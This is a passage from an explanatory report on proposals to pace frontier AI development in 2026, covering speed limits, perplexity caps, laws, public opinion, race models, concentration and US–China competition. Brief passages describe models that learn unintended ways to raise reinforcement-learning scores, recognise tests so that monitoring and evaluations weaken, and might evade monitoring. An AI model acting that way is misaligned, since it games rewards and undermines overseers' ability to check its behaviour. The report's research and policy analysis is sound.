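Under the speed limit, a developer could not use a significantly more powerful model to help build later ones for the first 60–90 days, with narrow exceptions for safety work. Amodei compares this to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 came out 69 days apart, so if the rule covered releases like these, researchers would usually work with the previous model instead of the newest. The rule would therefore slow the feedback from AI to AI research but not stop it.

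Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. It exempts alignment and security research, and the company decides which work qualifies. Tech Trenches considers this the weak point, because the same experiment can often make a model both safer and more capable.

UA.News describes two ways a law could pace AI development. It could cap the compute a company uses to increase capabilities, or it could forbid training and deploying models above a certain capability until the company has suitable safeguards. Amodei prefers the second and would leave the thresholds to a regulator.

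*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) describes how a cap on capabilities work could operate. Companies have a reason to relabel forbidden work as allowed work, so the definition is deliberately broad and would count some harmless research rather than miss research that speeds up progress. Safety research and serving customers would stay outside the cap. Work that needs little compute hardly affects the total, which makes the rule easier to apply, but the cap would do little to limit progress from clever ideas that need few experiments.

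Altman and Brockman propose limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it has adequate safeguards, beginning with the ability to monitor what its models do. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to get it. The main difference from Amodei's plan is that Altman and Brockman don't explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

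The word "pacing" covers all these ideas, and Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers this vagueness the main obstacle to implementing any of them. It is easy to support slowing frontier AI development but much harder to defend a particular way to do it. Leicht expects governments to try eventually and fears they will pick a bad method if nobody has prepared a better one.

Other critics think the proposals are too small. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He argues that this would probably require an international agreement. His group wants to pause AI research first and negotiate afterwards. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then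 build advanced AI first.

Amodei also argues that a leading company can pull the others towards better safety practices, because recruits and customers reward them. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that the same lead makes competitors hurry. Soon after the first essay, Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, which is some evidence for Amodei's view. But a rule about evaluators is much easier to copy than a six-week delay, and no other company has announced a delay to match Anthropic's.

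### How a perplexity limit would work

A cap on training compute weakens as methods improve. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes limiting a result of training instead. He suggests perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. Better methods and more compute both lower perplexity, so either would bring a developer closer to the limit.

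For every token in a test text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of ln p(correct token)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −2.30, so log-perplexity is 2.30/3, or about 0.77. Perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every actual next token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

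OpenAI measures its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities the company associates with each score. The middle column below assumes natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What appeared at about this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
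| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Not yet known |

These differences look small because much of any program, such as closing brackets and repeated names, is easy to predict. Later improvements must come mostly from the hard tokens, where prediction requires understanding what the program is for.

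Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on a safety milestone and a first limit based on perplexity and other measurements. No company would train a model past the limit until it had reached the milestone. The developers would then agree on the next limit and milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects current checks to get worse as models become better at detecting tests.

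He admits that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and OpenAI may not be testing for the ones that come next. This is a reason to stop at a known score before finding out, but it also makes the choice of score rather arbitrary. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date.

### Where it would fail

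The most serious problem is that perplexity describes only the pretrained model. Anthropic's chief scientist replied on 4 December with his own company's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes OpenAI's data and calls loss an excellent research tool, but finds it insufficient as a limit because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives examples, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

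| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. The problem has probably grown since then, because post-training now takes far more of the leading companies' compute than pretraining. A company that had reached the limit could spend more on reinforcement learning.

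Kaplan thinks this shift could make models less safe. If a reinforcement-learning task has a flaw, the model may learn to raise its score in ways its developers didn't intend. In Anthropic's automated tests, its bigger recent models behaved slightly better, with the misalignment score falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But the bigger models are also better at recognising tests, so nobody can be sure they really behave better.

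Comparing companies is also difficult because developers use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 760. A model that splits the file into 1,000 tokens has a loss per token of 0.76, while one that splits it into 800 has a loss per token of 0.95. Measuring loss per character would correct for the difference in tokens, but the companies would still need a common test that none of them had trained on. OpenAI's sample of private code favours models trained on similar code.

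A limit would also give companies a reason to make their models look worse than they are, the opposite of their incentive on a leaderboard. If the test consists of code, a company could leave much of its code out of pretraining and teach the model programming afterwards. Kaplan warns that loss would be easy to manipulate once it became a target. Manipulation would be harder if outside evaluators could see the training data.

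Mint's *What is perplexity metric* describes another weakness, which Pachocki himself lists. Even a perfect model could not reduce the loss to 0, because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows what the minimum is. Near that minimum, smaller reductions in loss would go with larger jumps in ability, so limits set at equal intervals of loss would allow bigger and bigger jumps.

Perplexity also cannot measure how much smarter than people a model is, although OpenAI calls it the closest thing to a model's IQ. Buck Shlegeris and three colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models of the time predicted the next token better than people did, so AI had already passed people by that measure.

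Kaplan would combine several measures: capability tests after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, data on how much AI speeds up research, embedded auditors, and a wait before a new model helps to build its successor. This would close the main gaps but be much harder to turn into a simple rule. Pachocki proposed using perplexity only alongside other measurements, so the two companies' chief scientists disagree more about how useful a single measurement can be than about the principle.

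### Governments

Governments have passed laws that make frontier developers disclose and manage risks, but none of those in force in Europe or the United States directly limits how fast capabilities advance. The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach these duties up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's October run rate, 3% of a year's turnover would be about $2.4 billion. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. A developer could avoid much of this by not selling the model in Europe, but it would lose its customers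 there.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, describe new frontier models when they release them and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earns in less than seven minutes. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

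SB 53 counts a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to figures from Kaplan's post in IT之家, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that, and many took much less, so most of a leading developer's models that year may not be frontier models under the law. Anthropic still has duties under the law if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but the example shows how quickly better methods can make a compute threshold outdated.

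The US government has relied mainly on agreements and individual orders. The White House accord of 29 September commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal penalties. The export order that made Anthropic switch off its two best models in June had a far more immediate effect, but it limited who could use those models and left Anthropic free to train new ones.

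At the end of November, Amodei was still asking Congress to legally limit AI development. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting leaked in October, according to UA.News, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it after a dispute over whether federal rules should override state laws. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can add to. Donald Trump has been sceptical of calls to slow down, so a binding limit is unlikely while he is president unless he changes his mind.

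The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue talking. This could help them avoid misunderstandings and perhaps negotiate limits later, but it doesn't restrict what either country's developers may train.

### Public opinion and data centres

Americans are more worried about AI than their government's policy suggests, but survey results depend on the question. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half were more concerned and 10% were more excited. The question was not about slowing AI development.

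In a Gallup poll in spring 2025, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. In a poll that autumn by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 64% said that nobody should develop AI that surpasses people, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Few people object to safety in a survey, where they give up nothing for it. None of these polls measured how many would accept higher prices, or vote for a candidate, to slow the development of the most advanced AI.

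People have had more influence where AI needs land, water and electricity. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted American data centre projects worth $64 billion that local opposition helped to block ($18 billion) or delay ($46 billion) between May 2024 and March 2025. In the following three months, it counted another 20 projects worth $98 billion.

These large sums are not comparable with a year's capital spending because they cover the full value of projects that companies would build over several years. A delayed project may also still go ahead, and a blocked one may move. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue, and its developer then continued with a plan outside the city limits. In the same month, St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium on new data centres, which applies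 only within that city.

Texas has gone beyond such local measures by pausing grid approvals. A power connection is harder to replace than a building site, although some companies generate their own electricity, as xAI did in Memphis with gas turbines.

Opposition to data centres limits the supply of compute regardless of whether it would be used to train frontier models, serve customers or store photographs. It also does nothing about data centres that already exist. If enough projects were blocked, the price of compute would rise for everyone, and the richest developers could still outbid the rest.

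### Whether development slowed in 2026

Spending did not slow. Capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was 93% higher in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute bills also rose steeply.

Capabilities appear to have advanced faster than before. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025. OpenAI's perplexity figures also suggest an acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the published scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year, after February 2026. Pachocki expects new abilities in a range that starts at 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate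 and less than five months at the later one.

A sevenfold change in loss does not mean that capability grew seven times as fast. The earlier line understates progress because it includes a period when reinforcement learning greatly improved OpenAI's models but barely changed their loss. The later line is based on a few models and one company's code. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation.

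The developers' pauses were too short to offset such changes. A company that stopped all progress for six weeks, which none of them did, would lose about 12% of a year's work. If its pace had also doubled, it would still achieve about 1.8 times as much that year as in a full year at its old pace. The pauses may well have slowed progress in 2026, but the published measurements can't separate a small delay from the acceleration around it.

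Anthropic's pretraining delay could not have affected those measurements, because the run was not due to start until November. Any effect will appear in the models of 2027, and it will be smaller if the experiments Anthropic continued during the delay speed up the new run.

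## How restraint and concentration affect each other

Each pause in 2026 was one company's decision. Whether companies would all pause together depends partly on how many there are. Suppose each developer has a 90% chance of accepting a common limit, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all of them accept it is then 73% for three developers, 35% for ten, and below 1% for the 47 developers of language models in the OECD's count. A regulator can also place evaluators inside three companies much more easily than inside 47.

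But in a small group, one member's refusal has a larger effect. If one of three equal developers stays out of an agreement, a third of frontier work continues at full speed. Large developers can also influence the rules. Anthropic, for example, has promoted its own draft bill in Congress.

An agreement among a few competitors to slow their work can also look like a cartel. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). A limit set by law would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would not need to agree with one another.

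### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give a simple model of why more competitors might mean less safety. It has four variables:

- n is the number of teams trying to build the first very powerful AI.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
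- e is enmity, or how much a team minds if another team succeeds, from 0 to 1.

The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Cutting precautions can raise a team's score by at most 1, so it rarely changes the winner if µ is large.

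Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The price is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the price:

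s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n)

If this value is more than 1, teams choose complete safety (s = 1). With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety and there is no disaster. With three teams, s falls to 0.67, and with five it falls to 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%.

The result changes if every team knows all the teams' capabilities. Let Δ be the capability gap between the top two teams, and let s be the leader's safety level. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level Δ below the leader's, which gives it a payoff of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e) × s. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to s = Δ/e, where the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it, so a leader with a narrow lead takes few precautions.

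This table applies the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to two situations.

| Situation | Teams | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

In this model, more teams usually mean more risk. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. The risk is never higher when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, than when they know more. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the other variables, and full knowledge can be safer when enmity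 is low and capability matters little.

As of late 2026, developers know their rivals' public scores but not their unreleased models. They could learn more about each other from inspections to enforce a limit, which would be dangerous if the agreement then collapsed. However, the formal model does not include such an agreement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites more recent work in which hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain.

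The model also assumes that only one team can win and, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, that a disaster would hurt all teams equally. Several AI companies have done well without being first, so the single-winner assumption probably exaggerates the pressure on them. Rivalry between the American and Chinese governments may be closer to the high-enmity case.

### When rivals would rather slow down

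Gan models the incentive to go faster rather than the incentive to neglect safety. In the model, three developers start with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and race to build one that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%. If each developer instead had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety but could still choose its speed, the chance would fall only to 53.6%.

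These numbers are illustrative, and the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The more useful finding is that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. Gan also concludes that the White House accord would not slow the race, because it lets every company choose its own speed.

Fear of disaster can make restraint stable, but the fear may have to be great. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which two players are either always safe or always unsafe. If both are safe, each earns 59 on average. An unsafe player facing a safe one earns 121.6, unless a disaster with probability p wipes out the gain. Staying safe against a safe rival therefore pays only if

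59 ≥ 121.6 × (1 − p), or p ≥ 0.515

Against an unsafe rival, a safe player earns 5.4 and an unsafe player earns 68 × (1 − p), so safety is the better choice only if p is at least 0.921. When p is between this threshold and the lower one for a safe rival, players do best by copying what they expect the other to do. An agreement could help most in this range because it can change those expectations. The exact thresholds depend on the payoffs in this game and don't apply to real companies.

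*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar split when two firms can change speed at any time. Evenly matched firms both pause if their capabilities are only slightly beyond what is safe, but race if they are far beyond it. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pausing. The result suggests that an agreement is easier to reach before capabilities are far beyond what is safe.

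### What a rule costs a small developer

Restraint can also change how many developers there are. Suppose a law makes every developer spend $20 million a year on risk assessments, audits and incident reports. This would cost Anthropic about 0.025% of its annual revenue, at its October run rate of $81 billion, but would cost a start-up with annual revenue of $100 million 20%.

If the start-up takes the $20 million from a $100 million training budget, the ratio of a leader's budget to the start-up's rises by a quarter. At the growth rates used earlier in the lag formula, this adds about five weeks to the start-up's lag. The duty also reduces the number of companies in the entry model. If followers share a market worth $40 billion a year and each has fixed costs of $100 million, there is room for √(40/0.1), or 20, of them. The duty raises each follower's fixed costs to $120 million, which leaves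 room for 18. The same duty would raise a frontier developer's fixed costs of $25 billion by less than 0.1%.

A size threshold removes most of this disadvantage. California's SB 53, for example, reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. If a duty cost $20 million to meet and had the same threshold, no company would spend more than 4% of its yearly revenue on it. But small developers can also build dangerous models, especially as training costs fall, and a company just below the threshold would have a reason to stay there.

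Chilson (2025) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that policymakers can best expand competition by removing old regulatory barriers and resisting new ones. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some supporters of open models suspect that large companies lobby for licences to avoid competing with open source. This suspicion is more plausible for a licence that everyone needs than for a duty that applies only to the largest companies. Built In's *How Trump’s ‘Big Beautiful Bill’ May Harm AI Development in the US* claims instead that blocking state regulation would entrench the largest companies. Its evidence is that they already had much more revenue than everyone else, which doesn't show what regulation would change.

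### Whether a slowdown entrenches the leaders

A freeze on development could harm small companies more than any paperwork would. David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models told NPR that whoever had the strongest model when a freeze began would dominate the market. He estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned that smaller companies might have to sell themselves to the leaders or close. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of companies with the most compute, capital and distribution. The AI company Perplexity urged scepticism whenever a company asks for rules that protect its market position.

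Bellamy, Frosst and Perplexity all have a commercial interest in the question. NPR also discloses that it receives financial support from Anthropic. The strength of their argument depends mainly on who would have to slow down.

A freeze that stopped everyone from training better models would prevent a follower six months behind from catching up. It would also save the leaders money. Much of their spending goes on keeping up with one another, so a limit on all of them could raise their profits, as a cartel would. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, wants to negotiate such a freeze with China, covering the training and release of new models.

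A ceiling on capability would instead let followers catch up, because the leader would reach it first and have to stop. The cost of reaching the ceiling would also keep falling. In the entry model's example with four developers, a ceiling that lowered the fixed cost from 25 to 4 without shrinking the market would make room for ten. The limits that OpenAI's leaders propose are closer to this design, though the safeguards required at each limit would add to the cost.

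Slowing AI progress for everyone could shrink the leader's advantage in capability even if followers stayed just as many months behind. If capability doubles every four months, a six-month lead is a 2.8-fold advantage. If progress speeds up to a doubling every two months, the same lead becomes an eightfold advantage, and returning to the old pace would bring it back down to 2.8-fold.

Critics of a slowdown also need to compare it with what would happen without one. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* argues that the industry is likely to become less competitive anyway, because the supply chain and the economics of large models favour established companies.

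### A research commons

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded Perplexity, objects to concentration even when its purpose is safety. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he criticises an Anthropic policy under which the company could secretly make its model's answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after complaints, but he thinks it should never have assumed it had the right to make that decision.

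He proposes that governments, philanthropists and companies pay for a research commons that would give scientists from many institutions frontier-scale compute and access to the best models. He compares it to the early internet, whose designers chose open protocols that anyone could build on. In his view, safety also depends on many independent researchers finding mistakes, as in medicine and aviation.

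Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that scarcity would push researchers towards methods the companies overlook. Such a commons would be unlikely to lead for long, given the evidence that compute explains most of the performance of the very best models. It could still test the companies' claims and train researchers who don't work for them.

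The comparison with the internet is weaker on safety, because an open model might give each user a copy of a dangerous capability, which an open protocol doesn't do. A commons that reached the frontier would also add a team to the race, unless it accepted the same limits as the companies. Its founders could reduce both problems by publishing safety research freely and deciding separately whether to release each model.

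### If only the United States slows down

Limiting American companies might also let China take the lead, though a December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argues that this is less likely than many people think. It estimates that Chinese models are 6–7 months behind American ones, and would be 13–14 months behind if Chinese developers could not follow the American leaders so closely.

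The analysis calls this advantage "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Besides distillation, copied methods and theft, it includes buying training data and reinforcement-learning tasks a few months after the leaders did, at a much lower price.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The lag formula with its original growth rates gives a similar 15 months. The institute estimates that distillation recovers about half of the 13 months for China, which leaves a lag of about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk thinks all forms of drafting together recover slightly more.

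ChinaTalk then considers two ways in which the United States might slow down. In one, the government limits what companies may use, such as compute or the AI systems that automate their research. ChinaTalk expects this to remove a significant part of the American lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes several times more compute. As a rough calculation, if a 16-fold compute advantage (four doublings) gives a lead of 13 months, each doubling adds about 3.3 months. American companies that gave up half their compute would lose about that much. If drafting still recovered 6.5 months for China, they would remain about three months ahead, and giving up three quarters of their compute instead would eliminate the lead.

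In the other scenario, companies keep developing models at full speed but test them for longer before release. If they held models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have no new models to distil during that time, so the gap between the two countries' best models might stay the same or even grow. Withholding a model also protects information that other defences can't, such as the actions a coding agent takes. OpenAI says testers' success in recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%, but customers can still see an agent's actions, and followers can train on them.

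ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without first reaching an agreement with China. American companies would lose some revenue, but not all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

Several of its assumptions are weak:

- The estimate for distillation relies on scarce evidence, including experiments with DeepSeek's R1. If distillation is worth much less than six months, delaying releases does much less to slow China.
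- The lead itself is uncertain. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch AI's average of seven, because American companies keep their best models private for longer. That makes nine months, not the 6–7 in its summary.
- Giving up some compute once costs a fixed number of months, but limits on growth or on automated research would reduce the lead every month. If American progress halved and Chinese progress didn't slow, a lead of 6.5 months would last 13 months. ChinaTalk would reply that Chinese developers slow down as they catch up, because they have less to copy.
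- A delay that withholds models from Chinese developers also withholds them from everyone else. The leading companies could use their unreleased models for research while smaller American and European developers waited. The national lead might survive because development had become more concentrated.

*China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives almost the same figures but probably relies on much of the same research. It also quotes David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, who put the lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts". Someone who believes this may reject even a small loss. Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin says it is a misunderstanding to think that China would win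 if the United States slowed down.

The United States is meanwhile trying to widen its lead. A rule in force since 19 November restricts large-scale rental of advanced chips abroad by companies headquartered in China. Some data centre operators that already serve such customers need permission to continue after 17 February 2027. The rule could delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which was planned for November, until early 2027 or later, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The article also cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that without any overseas compute the company's major releases could be more than a year apart instead of about six months.

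Remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. By the same rough calculation, Chinese developers would fall about 1.3 months further behind if they lost a quarter of their compute, and 2.8 months if they lost both sources. The loss would affect companies unequally because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have other income and apparently large stocks of Nvidia chips, while DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu need new models to attract money. American controls may therefore make China's AI industry more concentrated.

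In the long run, the controls could weaken American influence. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that the controls may speed up the move to Chinese chips and make it harder to reverse. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 is a critical year for finding out whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

### Openness as a strategic choice

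If developers published everything, no country or company could stay far ahead. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examines how openness would affect the AI race and control over advanced AI. He uses "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code and publishing methods as soon as possible, although a developer can also be open about its data, safety techniques or goals.

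He expects openness to be beneficial in the short term because it lets more people use existing methods at little cost. Openness might also reduce investment, since companies earn less from an idea that competitors can copy immediately. As very advanced AI gets closer, he worries mainly that openness would leave developers with nearly equal abilities. If a powerful system needed six more months of work before people could control it, a developer with a long lead could do that work, but one with close rivals might lose its lead by stopping to do it. The same applies if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

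In the race model, sharing methods would make µ smaller, because the teams' capabilities would differ less. With two teams, maximum enmity and full knowledge, reducing µ from 2 to 1 raises the risk of disaster from 42% to 67%.

Openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, but it also makes a "singleton" less likely. A singleton is a world order with one top-level decision-making body that can solve global coordination problems. Bostrom worries about what would happen without one if a future technology made attack much easier than defence.

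Who gains influence depends on what is scarce. If everyone has the same methods, compute matters more, which favours rich companies and governments. If compute is plentiful and only one idea is missing, a small group that finds it could take the lead. Frontier development in late 2026 looks more like the first case because its compute bills are enormous. Having many AI systems is not necessarily a safeguard, because systems based on the same public code may share the same flaw.

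Gan reaches almost the opposite conclusion about racing. If every developer published each discovery immediately, all would share one frontier and none could get ahead. Each would also bear the whole risk that its research added, so they would slow down to the pace they would choose if they decided together. The conclusions differ because Gan assumes complete openness, while Bostrom's developers are close but can still win. Gan accepts that real releases come late, that companies keep some research private and that foreign rivals can read what others publish. Today's open-weight models therefore fit Bostrom's concern better than Gan's ideal.

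Developers can also share some things and withhold others. Bostrom favours sharing safety methods and goals, and letting outsiders supervise a project's plans. A project can do all of this without publishing its most capable model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release based on a risk assessment, but finds no common standard for when developers should release advanced models openly.

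Governments may decide for developers how widely their models spread. In July 2026, Chinese regulators were reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about tighter controls on exporting AI models, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. The United States was considering how to limit the entry of the same models. Such controls could slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, but they would also leave many countries and small developers without a fallback if a closed supplier cuts them off.

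### Four possible outcomes

Restraint and concentration can combine in four ways, and some policies affect both. Strict chip controls, for instance, make limits easier to enforce but protect whoever already has chips.

| Outcome | What development would look like | What would push towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Few developers, restrained | Three or four companies, or a joint project, work under common limits with inspectors inside | A serious accident; an American–Chinese agreement; scarce chips; costly duties without exemptions |
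| Few developers, unrestrained | The leaders keep racing each other while everyone else falls further behind | Automated research; fast-growing budgets; better defences against distillation; voluntary accords without speed limits; fear of losing to China |
| Many developers, restrained | Followers catch up to a capability ceiling that no one may pass | A ceiling with affordable safeguards; cheaper training; shared safety methods; inspections that also cover small developers and open models |
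| Many developers, unrestrained | Many organisations work near the frontier and nobody can make them all stop | Open releases close to the frontier; successful distillation; plentiful Chinese chips; failed agreements |
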